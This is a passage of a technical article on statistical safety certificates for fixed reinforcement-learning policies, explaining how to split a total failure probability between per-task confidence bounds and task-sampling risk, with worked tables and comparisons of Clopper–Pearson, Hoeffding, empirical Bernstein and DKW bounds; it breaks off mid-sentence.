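# Dividing a failure probability between per-item bounds and sampling risk in statistical safety certificates

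## The certificate and its two sources of error

A statistical safety certificate is a claim about how a system will perform in situations that nobody has tested. To make one, testers run the system in a random sample of situations and infer from the results what share of all situations it handles well enough. Such certificates are useful for robots, vehicles and other machines whose control software is too complicated to analyse directly. The inference can fail in two ways. The sampled situations may be easier than the rest, and within a single situation the system may do better in the test runs than it does on average. The user sets a single limit on the chance of a false claim, which has to cover both sources of error.

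### A policy, 200 tasks and a threshold

Reinforcement learning produces a policy, a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does next. Suppose training is over and the policy is fixed. A tester draws n = 200 tasks independently from the population of tasks the policy may face, and runs the policy m = 1,000 times on each, for 200,000 runs in all. Each task is an *item*, the unit the tester draws at random; an item could also be an environment or an input to a program. Each run on an item is a *trial*. Before collecting any data, the tester fixes a performance threshold B, such as a success rate of 0.9, and a total failure probability δ = 0.01.

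Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) use a toy version of this set-up in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*. An agent must survive five steps to reach its goal, and at each step it slips with probability p, which differs from task to task. Its true performance on a task is (1 − p)^5, so with B = 0.9 the policy falls below B on every task where p exceeds about 0.021. Because they chose the distribution of p, they could compare a certificate from 250 sampled tasks and 1,000 trials per task with the truth, and the certificate held. For a real robot, no formula gives the true performance, so the tester has to rely on the trials.

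Write J(x) for the true performance on item x, the average result that unlimited trials would give, and θ for the fraction of the population with J(x) < B. This θ is a fixed number that nobody knows. The certificate states

Pr(θ ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the outer probability runs over the whole data collection, that is, over the draw of the 200 items and over all 200,000 trials. The risk level ε comes out of the data, and the smaller it is, the stronger the claim. Computer scientists call guarantees of this shape "probably approximately correct", or PAC, after a theory of learning that Leslie Valiant published in 1984. "Probably" refers to the confidence 1 − δ and "approximately" to the remaining risk ε.

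A third probability, β, arises when the tester estimates performance on a single item. The three are easy to confuse, and the safest way to tell them apart is to ask what one would have to repeat to observe each.

In the certificate, ε is an upper bound on the chance that the policy's true performance on a newly drawn item is below B. It does not bound the chance that a single trial fails. For example, a policy with a success rate of 0.91 on every item meets B = 0.9 on all of them but still fails in 9% of trials.

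If we repeated one item's 1,000 trials many times, each batch would yield a lower bound on the item's true performance, and at most a fraction β of these bounds would be too high. A small β does not mean that the item is likely to meet B.

If the whole procedure were repeated many times, with 200 new items, new trials and a new ε each time, at most a fraction δ of the repetitions would end in a false certificate. This does not mean that a particular certificate, once issued, is false with probability δ.

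### Two standard tools

The lower bound for a single item usually comes from a method that Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. The method inverts the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of successes at a given success rate. After s successes in m trials, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound is the success rate at which s or more successes would have probability exactly β. At any lower rate, s or more successes would be less likely. The bound therefore exceeds the true rate only when s is so high that, at the true rate, s or more successes have probability below β. This means the bound is wrong with probability at most β, whatever the true rate is.

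With β = 0.01, an item on which the policy succeeds in 950 of 1,000 trials gets a lower bound of about 0.932. If all 1,000 trials succeed, the bound is 0.01^(1/1000), or 0.9954. The normal approximation would instead give a lower bound of exactly 1, because it estimates the spread from the data and that estimate is zero. Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, call the Clopper–Pearson interval "conservatively valid", meaning that its coverage is at least the stated level for every possible true value, at any sample size.

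The method requires independent trials with two outcomes. For graded outcomes in a known range, Schnitzer and colleagues list several substitutes. The simplest, Hoeffding's inequality, subtracts from the average a fixed margin of √(ln(1/β)/2m) times the width of the range. For outcomes between 0 and 1, with m = 1,000 and β = 0.01, the margin is 0.048, so an average of 0.95 supports a lower bound of only 0.902. The margin is this large because the inequality has to hold even for the most variable outcomes possible in the range.

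The second tool is the union bound. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. This holds however the events are related, because overlap can only make the true figure smaller than the sum. If each of 200 per-item bounds is wrong with probability at most 0.00001, the chance that any of them is wrong is at most 0.002. If each is wrong with probability up to 0.01, the sum is 2, and the union bound gives no information.

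### With exact knowledge of every item

If the tester knew J(x) exactly for each sampled item, they would need neither trials nor β, and could assign all of δ to the risk that the 200 items misrepresent the population.

If none of the sampled items falls short, the calculation takes one line. Were the true fraction θ larger than ε, the chance of drawing n items without meeting a single one below B would be (1 − θ)^n, which is smaller than (1 − ε)^n. Setting (1 − ε)^n equal to δ gives

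ε = 1 − δ^(1/n) = 1 − 0.01^(1/200) = 0.0228.

With 99% confidence, at most 2.28% of all tasks have true performance below B. No procedure that starts from trials can be expected to give a lower figure, and 2.28% is the benchmark for every division of δ.

When k of the n items fall short, the same reasoning uses the chance of k or fewer shortfalls. The certified risk level is the ε that solves

Σ C(n, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(n−i) = δ, with i running from 0 to k,

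where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of n. This is the Clopper–Pearson method again, now as an upper bound and with items in the place of trials. Call the solution U(k; δ). For n = 200 and δ = 0.01 it is 0.0228 with no shortfalls, 0.0327 with one and 0.0414 with two. The dependence on δ is much gentler. Demanding ten times the reliability, δ = 0.001, moves the result without shortfalls only from 0.0228 to 0.0339.

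At least one published analysis in reinforcement learning makes this assumption. *High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning* (Kostas, Chandak and colleagues, 2021) presents algorithms with probabilistic guarantees for unseen environments drawn from the same distribution as the training environments. As Schnitzer and colleagues point out, the analysis assumes that performance on each sampled task is available in closed form, with no estimation error.

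### Older relatives of the same bound

The formula is much older than reinforcement learning. In the 1940s, statisticians working on industrial quality control derived tolerance limits, which are values beyond which at least a given share of a population lies, with a given confidence. In a well-known example, we can be 95% confident that at least 95% of a population lies above the lowest of 59 independent draws, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05.

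Control engineers reached the same expression through the scenario approach. An engineer often needs a design that satisfies a constraint for all of the infinitely many values of some uncertain quantity. The scenario approach imposes the constraint only at N randomly sampled values and finds the best design that satisfies those. In 2008, Marco Campi and Simone Garatti worked out how likely this design is to violate the constraint at a new value for convex problems, where any local optimum is a global one. Under the theorem, which Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) restate in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, the required N depends on the violation probability, the confidence and the number of variables in the design, but not on the distribution of the uncertain quantity.

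With a single variable, the theorem's condition reduces to (1 − ε)^N ≤ δ. In the running example, that variable is the performance level the tester promises, and the highest level that all 200 items meet is the lowest of their true performances. Samari and colleagues also give a simpler formula for N, which replaces the binomial sum with a logarithm, but it requires about 490 items to certify ε = 0.0228, while the exact condition requires 200.

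The engineer may also discard some of the worst samples before fitting the design. O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, use a version of the theorem with r discarded samples. For one variable, its bound is the binomial sum that defines U(r; δ). They use this version to connect the scenario approach with conformal prediction, which builds a region meant to contain the next observation with a chosen probability. Conformal prediction scores each sample by how badly it fits, sorts the scores, and sets the region's boundary at a chosen rank. O'Sullivan and colleagues showed that this sorting is a scenario problem with one variable and some discarded samples.

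Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, estimated the set of states that a physical system can reach and added a third method to the comparison, the holdout method. It fixes the region first, counts how many fresh samples land outside it, and inverts the binomial distribution to get U(k; δ). They proved that conformal prediction and the scenario approach with discarding produce identical regions when their parameters match, because both then place the boundary at the same ranked sample. They found the matching equations numerically unstable, so they used large samples instead. With 72,347 samples the two regions were nearly the same. With 1,047 samples and settings closer to common use, conformal prediction cut the volume of the original region by 3.2 and the scenario approach by only 0.2, so the two methods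 do not agree by default.

The holdout method uses the number of violations k that the tester observes, whereas conformal prediction requires its rank to be fixed before the data arrive. To let conformal prediction use the observed k, Dietrich and colleagues had to make its guarantee hold for every possible count at once. With K samples there are K + 1 possible counts, so the union bound allots only δ/(K + 1) to each, and the resulting bound is strictly looser. In simulations of a chaotic oscillator, averaged over 50 runs, the holdout bound on the violation probability was 0.0226 with 1,500 samples, against 0.0280 for conformal prediction. With 15,000 samples, the bounds were 0.0073 and 0.0084. Dividing δ by K + 1 in the running example would raise its 0.0228 to 0.0483.

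Coppola and Mazo have a more basic objection to using conformal prediction for this purpose. Its guarantee is about the region the method outputs, and after bad samples that region can be the whole space, which trivially contains the next observation. In their worked example with two samples, the guarantee holds even when the unsafe probability is above the limit, only because the method outputs the whole space often enough. It is therefore a mistake to read the guarantee as a limit on the unsafe probability.

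The task certificate avoids both difficulties. The policy and B are fixed before anyone draws an item, so the certificate is a holdout bound and can use the observed k without an added penalty.

### With trials in place of exact knowledge

In practice, the tester does not know the items' exact performances. The tester has only 200 lower bounds, one per item, and the shortfall count k is the number of these bounds that lie below B. This count may differ from the number of sampled items that truly fall short, which the binomial argument requires.

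Correct lower bounds can make the count of shortfalls too high but never too low. If an item's true performance is below B, a correct bound is also below B, because it is no higher than the true performance, and the item counts as a shortfall. Some items that perform well enough also count as shortfalls. For example, an item with 920 successes in 1,000 trials has a lower bound of 0.898 at β = 0.01, so it counts against the policy when B = 0.9, although its true success rate may well be 0.92. This overcounting makes ε larger, but the certificate remains true.

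A wrong bound can hide a shortfall. Suppose the true performance on some task is 0.89, but an unusually good batch of trials yields a lower bound of 0.905. The item passes, and k is too small by one. With w wrong bounds among the 200, the true number of shortfalls can be as high as k + w. If the tester sees no shortfalls but one is hidden, the certificate should give U(1; δ) = 0.0327 instead of 0.0228.

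At β = 0.01, up to two of the 200 bounds will be wrong on average. Many of these errors will be harmless, because a bound that is slightly too high matters only when the true performance is below B and the bound is not. But the tester cannot tell which bounds are wrong or how many items are just below the threshold, so a certificate meant to hold for any population must allow for the worst case. Schnitzer and colleagues do this by counting how many of the bounds must hold.

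A tester who ignores this and reports 0.0228 at 99% confidence therefore claims too much. Lowering β makes wrong bounds rarer, but it also reduces every lower bound, so more good items count as shortfalls, and the chance of a wrong bound never reaches zero. The certificate must include the remaining chance either in δ, as a greater chance that the whole claim is false, or in ε, as an allowance for bad items that passed. Which of the three probabilities should account for a wrong per-item bound?

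## Requiring every per-item bound to hold

The simplest answer is to charge wrong bounds to δ. The tester insists that all 200 per-item bounds hold at once and treats a single wrong one as a failure of the whole certificate. By the union bound, the chance of at least one wrong bound is at most nβ. The rest of δ is the sampling share δ_s, which covers the risk that the 200 tasks misrepresent the population. Together they make up the user's limit:

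nβ + δ_s = δ.

With n = 200 and δ = 0.01, β has to be smaller than 0.00005, which is 200 times less than in the examples so far. How much this weakens the certificate depends on how quickly the per-item bounds widen as β falls.

### How the bounds widen

Hoeffding's margin for outcomes between a and b is (b − a)√(ln(1/β)/2m), which grows very slowly as β falls because it depends on β only through the square root of a logarithm. For outcomes between 0 and 1 and m = 1,000 trials, making β 400 times smaller, from 0.01 to 0.000025, raises the margin from 0.048 to 0.073. The tester could bring it back to 0.048 with 2.3 times as many trials.

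The Clopper–Pearson bound has no simple formula in general, but when every trial succeeds it equals β^(1/m), which is about ln(1/β)/m below 1. The same cut in β lowers this bound from 0.9954 to 0.9895. For an item with 950 successes in 1,000 trials, it lowers the bound from 0.932 to 0.916. The margins between the observed success rate and these bounds grow by a larger factor than Hoeffding's, but they remain far smaller.

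The difference matters in statistical model checking, which estimates probabilities in a model of a system by simulating it many times. In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) calculated how many runs it takes to estimate a probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality for proportions requires 18,445 runs and Clopper–Pearson requires at most 9,701, so there is little reason to use Hoeffding for trials that either succeed or fail.

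Graded outcomes, such as a total reward, leave more choice. Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil published an empirical Bernstein bound in 2009 that takes account of how much the outcomes vary. With average μ̂ and sample variance V, the lower bound is

μ̂ − √(2V ln(2/β)/m) − 7(b − a) ln(2/β)/(3(m − 1)).

The square root covers only the variance term, and the range term is subtracted separately. The logarithms contain a 2 because half of β covers the variance estimate and half covers the average. The range term shrinks as 1/m rather than 1/√m, so it matters less as trials accumulate. But it grows with ln(1/β) rather than its square root, so it is more sensitive to a small β than Hoeffding's margin is.

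The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality instead puts a band around the entire distribution of outcomes. With probability at least 1 − β, the observed share of outcomes below each level is within q = √(ln(2/β)/2m) of the true share, at all levels simultaneously. To turn the band into a lower bound on the average, the tester assumes the worst distribution inside it. This means replacing the best fraction q of the outcomes, rounded up to a whole number of trials, with the lowest possible value a and averaging again. With β = 0.000025 and m = 1,000, the best 76 outcomes become a. The average falls only slightly if even the best outcomes are well below b.

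Take an item whose outcomes are 0.4 and 0.6 equally often, on a scale from 0 to 1. The lower bounds lie below the average of 0.5 by the following margins:

| Bound | m = 1,000, β = 0.01 | m = 1,000, β = 0.000025 | m = 100, β = 0.000025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.048 | 0.073 | 0.230 |
| DKW | 0.031 | 0.046 | 0.144 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.023 | 0.041 | 0.314 |

Schnitzer and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the three bounds on Cheetah and Walker, two simulated robots whose total reward per run lies between 0 and 1,000. They used β = 0.0001 and between 100 and 1,000 trials per task. Empirical Bernstein tended to be tightest with many trials, DKW was often the most competitive with few, and DKW beat Hoeffding throughout. Empirical Bernstein does worse with few trials because of its range term. With 100 trials, that term subtracts 233 points from the average reward,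 which is more than Hoeffding's entire margin of 215. With 1,000 trials, it subtracts 23. Empirical Bernstein is therefore a poor choice for a tester who plans few trials per task and a very small β, even if the policy's results vary little.

### Why normal approximations are unsafe at small β

A normal approximation subtracts z standard errors from the average, where z comes from the normal curve and depends on β. For β = 0.01, z is 2.33, and for β = 0.000025, it is 4.06. The normal curve approximates the binomial distribution well near the middle but badly far out in the tails, and a smaller β moves the calculation further into the tails.

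For a task with a true success rate of exactly 0.9, the normal lower bound at β = 0.01 exceeds 0.9 when at least 920 of 1,000 trials succeed. This happens with probability 0.018, almost twice the stated level. At β = 0.000025, the bound exceeds 0.9 when at least 933 trials succeed, which has probability 0.00016, more than six times the stated level. Over 200 such tasks, the probabilities at this smaller β add up to 0.031, about three times δ, while the tester would believe they add up to only half of δ.

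The problem is worse for tasks that nearly always succeed. If the true rate is 0.995, all 1,000 trials succeed with probability 0.0067. The normal lower bound is then 1, which exceeds the true rate, whatever β the tester has chosen. Lowering β therefore cannot bring the bound's error probability below 0.0067.

Graded outcomes have the same problem when a rare outcome contributes much of the average. Budde and colleagues built a small model in which nearly all of the expected reward comes from an outcome with a probability of about one in 1,000, and they simulated it 500 times per estimate. The normal interval with a nominal 95% confidence contained the true value only about 39% of the time. In the other 61% of cases, the rare outcome did not occur in any of the 500 runs. They also surveyed the available tools and found that several, including the widely used model checker PRISM, use intervals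 based on the normal approximation.

### Dividing 0.01 between the bounds and the sample

The certificate can go wrong in two ways. First, one or more of the per-item bounds may be too high, which has probability at most nβ. Second, the draw of tasks may be unlucky, meaning that U(k*; δ_s) is less than the true fraction θ, where k* is the number of sampled tasks whose true performance is below B. The binomial argument for exactly known performances limits the probability of this to δ_s.

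If neither happens, the shortfall count k is at least k*, because correct bounds never make the count too low. U rises with the count, which gives

U(k; δ_s) ≥ U(k*; δ_s) ≥ θ.

The tester can therefore report ε = U(k; δ_s). This bound is false with probability at most nβ + δ_s, even if failures of the per-item bounds and of the sampling bound are dependent.

Requiring every bound to hold makes a certificate impossible if β is too large. In their grid-world experiment, Schnitzer and colleagues used 200 tasks, 1,000 trials per task, δ = 0.01 and β = 0.0001. With these settings nβ is 0.02, twice δ, so a tester with this requirement can't certify anything. Schnitzer and colleagues can still issue a certificate because their method allows a few bounds to be wrong.

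They also recommend choosing β at or below about δ/n, and report that β ≈ δ/n gave nearly the best certificates in their runs. Under the all-must-hold rule, β = δ/n = 0.00005 is slightly too large. The per-item bounds use up all of δ, so δ_s is zero and the only valid ε is 1. But if the tester uses the independence of trials on different tasks, the chance that all 200 bounds hold is at least (1 − β)^200 = 0.99005, slightly more than the 0.99 that the union bound gives. The tester can use the difference of 0.00005 as δ_s, which gives ε = 0.0484, more than twice the benchmark of 0.0228.

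Smaller values of β give much better results. The table shows how the certificate changes with the share of δ given to the per-item bounds. The fourth column gives the number of successes in 1,000 trials that a task needs for its Clopper–Pearson bound to reach B = 0.9, and the last column applies if no task falls short.

| Share of δ for the bounds | β | Hoeffding margin | Successes needed | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
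| 1% | 0.0000005 | 0.085 | 944 | 0.0228 |
| 10% | 0.000005 | 0.078 | 940 | 0.0233 |
| 50% | 0.000025 | 0.073 | 937 | 0.0261 |
| 90% | 0.000045 | 0.071 | 936 | 0.0339 |
| 99% | 0.0000495 | 0.070 | 936 | 0.0450 |

The per-item bounds are demanding mainly because β is small. At β = 0.01, a task would need 922 successes, and requiring all 200 bounds to hold raises this to at least 936. Raising the per-item share from 10% to 90% changes that number by only four, but it affects the last column much more. A tester who expects every task to be well above the threshold should therefore give the per-item bounds a small share. With a 10% share, the certificate is only 0.0005 worse than with exact knowledge of every task.

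The advice changes when some tasks are close to the threshold. Suppose one task has 938 successes and all the others have more than 940. With a share of 50%, the task passes and ε is 0.0261. With a share of 10%, it counts as a shortfall and ε is U(1; 0.009) = 0.0333. The smaller share lowers ε by 0.0028 if every task still passes, but raises it by 0.0072 if one falls short.

In an extreme case, every task has a true success rate of 0.94. If the per-item bounds get 10% of the failure probability, each task passes with a probability of about 53%. That rises to about 68% at a share of 50% and 73% at 90%. The expected number of shortfalls among 200 tasks falls from about 93 to 63 and then to 54. Although all of these tasks are good, many fall short under any division. Running more trials per task would help far more than improving the division.

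### The marginal-loss rule

These cases follow a general rule. Suppose the tester wants to minimise the sum of two losses, L₁(δ₁) + L₂(δ₂), subject to δ₁ + δ₂ = δ. The method of Lagrange multipliers adds a term λ(δ₁ + δ₂ − δ) to the sum and sets the derivative with respect to each share to zero. The result is

L₁′(δ₁) = L₂′(δ₂) = −λ.

At the best division, a small unit of δ reduces the loss by the same amount on either side. If it reduced the loss more on one side, the tester could lower the total loss by moving some δ there.

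Many statistical margins have the form c√ln(1/δ), where the constant c depends on the number of samples and the range of the outcomes. The derivative of such a margin is −c/(2δ√ln(1/δ)). Equating two of these derivatives gives

δ₁/δ₂ = (c₁/c₂) × √(ln(1/δ₂)/ln(1/δ₁)).

The root is close to 1 unless the shares differ enormously, so the shares are roughly proportional to c₁ and c₂. If one margin's constant is three times the other's, that margin should get about three quarters of δ.

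But the tester gains little by choosing the best split. An equal split of δ = 0.01 gives each side 0.005, and √(ln 200/ln 100) is 1.07, so each margin is 7% wider than it would be with all of δ. In the example with constants in the ratio 3 to 1, moving from an equal split to three quarters and one quarter reduces the total by about 1.3%.

In the task certificate, the two losses are in different units. The sampling share affects ε, a fraction of tasks, while β affects the Hoeffding margin w, which is an amount of performance. To compare them, the tester needs to know how many tasks become shortfalls when w grows. Let f be the density of tasks just above the effective threshold B + w, so that widening the margin by a small amount t turns a fraction ft of the tasks into shortfalls. The combined loss is then roughly ε + fw. With the no-shortfall formula for ε as an approximation, the rule gives

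nβ/δ_s ≈ fn/(4mw(1 − ε)).

For n = 200 and m = 1,000, the right-hand side is about 0.7f. If 1% of the tasks fall in a band of performance 0.01 wide, f is 1 and the bounds should get about 40% of δ. If 5% do, f is 5 and the bounds should get nearly 80%. If none do, f is zero and the bounds' share should be as small as the tester is willing to make it.

Here too, a split somewhat away from the best one does almost as well. By the same approximation, an equal split is worse than the best one by about 0.0001 at f = 1 and 0.004 at f = 5. An equal split is a sensible default because the tester must choose before seeing the trials and rarely knows f. To justify giving the bounds a smaller share, the tester needs earlier evidence that nearly all tasks are comfortably above the threshold.

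### Division inside a single item

Sometimes the bound for one item depends on many smaller estimates, so β has to be divided again. For example, in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024) certify a policy for environments that are not known exactly. They model each environment as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions and a probability for each transition between states. They simulate the environment, count how often each transition occurs, and put a confidence interval around the transition's probability. They then calculate the policy's performance in the worst model consistent with all the intervals. If every interval contains the true probability, this value is a valid lower bound on the policy's performance in that environment.

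The bound for one environment may fail with probability 0.0001, which plays the role of β. The method divides this probability equally among the unknown transitions and relies on the union bound. One test problem, in which a drone must reach a target zone without hitting obstacles, has 4,096 states and 86,912 transitions. If all the transitions are unknown, each interval may fail with a probability of about 0.000000001.

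Dividing β by almost 87,000 raises the normal quantile, which sets the number of standard errors on each side of the estimate, only from 3.9 to 6.1. Each interval becomes about 1.6 times as wide, and roughly 2.4 times as much data would restore the original width. With up to a million simulated runs per environment, the guaranteed probability that the drone completes its task was 0.7100, compared with 0.7110 in the true models of the sampled environments. Knowledge of the model's structure also helped, because a transition needed no interval where the effect of a parameter was known exactly, and transitions known to share the same probability could pool their counts.

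The method for constructing the intervals is unreliable at such small failure probabilities. The three authors use the Wilson score interval with a continuity correction, a refined normal approximation that Budde and colleagues list among the sound methods. The correction is very nearly sufficient at 95% confidence, but not at 6.1 standard errors. Suppose a transition has a true probability of 0.0000006, and the simulations visit its state and action 10,000 times. If the transition occurs even once, the formula gives a lower limit of about 0.00000066, which is above the true probability. This happens with probability 0.006, around ten million times the intended failure probability for that side of the interval. A transition this rare may hardly affect the policy's performance, and the problem is milder for common transitions. Still, the proof requires every interval to hold, and Clopper–Pearson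 intervals would avoid the problem.

The drone problem also has an outer level of division, across environments. The guarantee uses 300 environments, each with a failure probability of 0.0001. These add up to 0.03, which exceeds the total failure probability δ of 0.01, so the all-must-hold rule would again give no certificate. The theorem in the paper tolerates some wrong bounds for this reason. To use the all-must-hold rule, the tester could reduce the failure probability per environment to 0.0000167, which would leave half of δ for sampling. The normal quantile for each transition would then rise from about 6.1 to 6.4.

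A tester who only wants to know how well a fixed policy performs can often avoid the inner division by running the policy and applying Clopper–Pearson to the number of successes, which gives one bound from one estimate. The model is useful when the tester also wants to compute a policy from it, or when the property has no time limit and a finite run may not show whether it holds.

### The price of many simultaneous claims

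Other fields divide a failure probability in the same way, and several recent papers report what it costs. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, certify a system that answers only when it seems reliable enough and otherwise abstains. They want a separate guarantee for each group of inputs, such as each tool that an AI agent can call. In one calculation, the true error rate is 5%, the certified limit is 10%, and all guarantees together may fail with probability 0.05. They asked how many examples a group needs to have an 80% chance of obtaining its certificate:

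| Simultaneous guarantees | Failure probability for each | Examples needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 179 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 287 |
| 50 | 0.001 | 450 |
| 500 | 0.0001 | 600 |

Making 500 times as many guarantees requires only 3.4 times as many examples per group. The distance between the true error rate and the limit matters much more. With 50 groups, raising the true error rate from 5% to 9% increases the requirement from 450 examples to 13,407. Likewise, whether a task passes its per-item bound depends much more on how far its true performance is above B than on whether β is 0.001 or 0.0001.

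Priye and colleagues also tried unequal shares. Any set of shares is valid if the tester fixes it before the certification data arrive and the shares sum to at most δ. If the tester knew each group's size and error rate exactly, the best unequal shares raised the fraction of inputs the system could answer under a certificate by 0.038 on average. Estimating these quantities from a planning sample reduced the gain to 0.011, which was positive in 68% of cases. Where equal shares were already close to the best, estimation noise could make the result slightly worse.

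This gain comes from knowing that some groups are harder than others. The tasks in the running example are random draws from one population, and the tester has no reason to favour one over another before the trials begin, so equal shares of nβ are the natural choice.

### How much the union bound gives away

The union bound can overstate a risk because it ignores overlap. For the 200 per-item bounds, the overstatement is tiny. With β = 0.000025, the sum is 0.005. If the errors are independent and each bound fails with probability exactly β, the true chance of at least one wrong bound is 0.0049876. The Šidák correction, the exact formula for independent events, would let the tester raise β from 0.00002500 to 0.00002506, which would not visibly change any entry in the table of shares.

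Published comparisons mostly show small gains too, even when the probability being divided is larger. *SafeRestore* (2026) certifies software that restores damaged industrial images and divides a failure probability of 0.10 equally between two error rates. Giving each error rate the full 0.10, which is more than any valid division would allow, moved the largest bound by roughly one percentage point, and the certificates that had missed their target by 0.012 to 0.018 still missed it. *Certified Domain Consistency for Multi-Domain Retrieval* (2026) limits how many search results come from the wrong subject area. Switching from the union bound to the Šidák correction there lowered one certificate from 0.709 to 0.693.

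Events that often occur together leave more room for improvement because they overlap more. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) bounds the chance that at least one of two steps in an automated security system goes wrong. Adding separate bounds for the two steps gave 0.106, and subtracting a certified minimum for the overlap between their failures reduced this to 0.099. Much of the remaining slack came from auditing the steps separately, since each bound had its own safety margin.

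The loss is also modest in product testing. Schultzberg (2026), in *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*, analysed 1,296 experiments at the music service Spotify, where teams test a change on several measures of success at once. Bonferroni correction divides the error probability equally under the union bound. With more powerful methods that keep the same overall error limit, the share of experiments in which teams adopted the change would have been 4 to 5 percentage points higher. The advantage almost disappeared when few of the measures had truly changed.

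One of those methods, which Sture Holm published in 1979, can improve the task certificate. The tester ranks the tasks by their number of successes and allots the per-item bounds a total of, for example, δ₁ = 0.005. The best task has to pass at β = 0.005/200, the next at 0.005/199, and so on down to the last at 0.005. The tester stops at the first task that fails and counts it and all the remaining tasks as shortfalls. The chance that any task with true performance below B passes is still at most 0.005. If the other 199 tasks pass, the weakest needs only 925 successes instead of 937. In Schultzberg's data the gain was smallest when few measures had changed, but a good policy meets B on most tasks, which favours Holm's method.

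This improvement leaves the tester with less information about each task. Equal division gives every task a numerical lower bound, and all of these bounds hold together with the stated confidence. With Holm's method, the tester learns only that a task meets B, a threshold that has to be fixed in advance. Schultzberg prefers equal division for a similar reason, because Spotify's teams want to know how large an effect is as well as whether there is one.

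The all-must-hold rule wastes much more by reserving part of δ for harmless errors on tasks that truly meet B. Suppose that 2% of the population falls short, so that about four of the 200 sampled tasks are bad. Only the bounds for those four can make the shortfall count too low, and the chance that any of them does so is at most 4β, which is 0.0001 when β = 0.000025. The rule reserves 0.005. The tester doesn't know which tasks are bad, or how many, and so has to reserve failure probability for all 200.

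## Allowing some per-item bounds to fail

Requiring every per-item bound to hold is stricter than necessary. One wrong bound can hide at most one bad task, and a certificate that allows for one hidden bad task is still useful. The tester can therefore add an allowance of a few failures to the shortfall count, and reserve part of δ only for the chance that more bounds fail than the allowance covers.

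### Counting with j tolerated failures

Before collecting any data, the tester chooses a number j of tolerated failures. Let W be the unknown number of wrong bounds among the n items. Each bound is wrong with probability at most β, and the trials on different items are independent, so W exceeds j with probability at most P(Bin(n, β) > j), where Bin(n, β) is a binomial variable with n draws and success chance β. Unlike the union bound in the all-must-hold rule, this limit requires independence, and a fault that affects many items at once would invalidate it.

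If at most j bounds are wrong, at most j bad items have passed, so the true number of bad items in the sample, k*, is at most k + j. Unless the draw of items is unlucky, θ is at most U(k*; δ_s), as under the all-must-hold rule, and therefore at most U(k + j; δ_s).

The certificate can be false only if more than j bounds fail or the draw of items is unlucky. By the union bound, the two probabilities add up to at most δ if the tester sets

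δ_s = δ − P(Bin(n, β) > j) and ε = U(k + j; δ_s).

With j = 0 this is the all-must-hold rule again, except that the exact binomial probability replaces nβ.

Take the running example with β = 0.00005, the value at which the all-must-hold rule almost breaks down. The chance of at least one wrong bound among 200 is 0.00995, which uses up nearly all of δ = 0.01. The chance of at least two is only 0.00005, and the chance of at least three is 0.0000002. When nβ is small, the chance of more than j wrong bounds is roughly (nβ)^(j+1)/(j+1)!, so each further tolerated failure cuts it by a large factor. With j = 1, the tester keeps δ_s = 0.00995 for sampling, and if no task falls short,

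ε = U(1; 0.00995) = 0.0328.

Without the tolerated failure, the same β gives ε = 0.0484. If every task were known exactly, ε would be 0.0228, so most of the remaining loss comes from assuming one hidden bad task.

### When a tolerated failure is worth its price

The next table gives the best j for several values of β in the running example, again with no shortfalls. The second column is the number of successes in 1,000 trials that a task needs to reach B = 0.9.

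| β | Successes needed | Best j | Chance of more than j wrong bounds | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000025 | 937 | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.0261 |
| 0.00005 | 936 | 1 | 0.00005 | 0.0328 |
| 0.0001 | 934 | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.0328 |
| 0.0005 | 931 | 1 | 0.0047 | 0.0362 |
| 0.001 | 929 | 2 | 0.0011 | 0.0421 |
| 0.01 | 922 | 6 | 0.0043 | 0.0755 |

If every task is comfortably above the threshold, tolerating failures is a mistake. With one tolerated failure, ε is at least 0.0327, even if all of δ is left for sampling. The all-must-hold rule gives an ε of 0.0261 with an equal split, and its ε exceeds 0.0327 only when the per-item bounds use more than about 87% of δ.

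The comparison changes once a few tasks fall between the two pass marks. Suppose one tester uses β = 0.000025, tolerates no failures and has a pass mark of 937 successes, while a second uses β = 0.0001, tolerates one failure and has a pass mark of 934. If one task has 935 successes and all the others have more than 940, that task counts as a shortfall only for the first tester, who reports ε = 0.0366, while the second still reports 0.0328. With two such tasks, the first tester's figure rises to 0.0455 and the second's stays at 0.0328.

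The benefit is largest when the whole population is close to the threshold. If every task has a true success rate of 0.94, the all-must-hold rule with an equal split produces about 63 shortfalls among the 200 tasks, and ε is about 0.40. With β = 0.0005 and one bound allowed to fail, a task needs only 931 successes, the expected number of shortfalls drops to about 21, and ε is about 0.18. None of these tasks is bad, so both certificates are far too pessimistic, but allowing one bound to fail removes more than half of the error.

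Raising β from 0.000025 to 0.0005 reduces Hoeffding's margin for outcomes between 0 and 1 from 0.073 to 0.062. The tester could instead keep the margin at 0.073 and run about 28% fewer trials per task.

Tolerating failed bounds raises ε by less in absolute terms when the sample of tasks is larger, because each tolerated failure is a smaller fraction of the sample. With 2,000 tasks and β = 0.0001, the tester needs to tolerate two failures and can certify ε = 0.0043 if no task falls short. Exact knowledge would give 0.0023. Requiring every bound to hold and splitting the failure probability equally between the bounds and sampling risk would give 0.0026, but each task would then need 941 successes rather than 934.

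### The two published theorems

Schnitzer and his co-authors published this relaxation in two forms. The earlier one is in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, where Schnitzer and colleagues write N for the number of environments, γ for the per-environment failure probability and η for the total. In their Theorem 1, the risk bound ε solves

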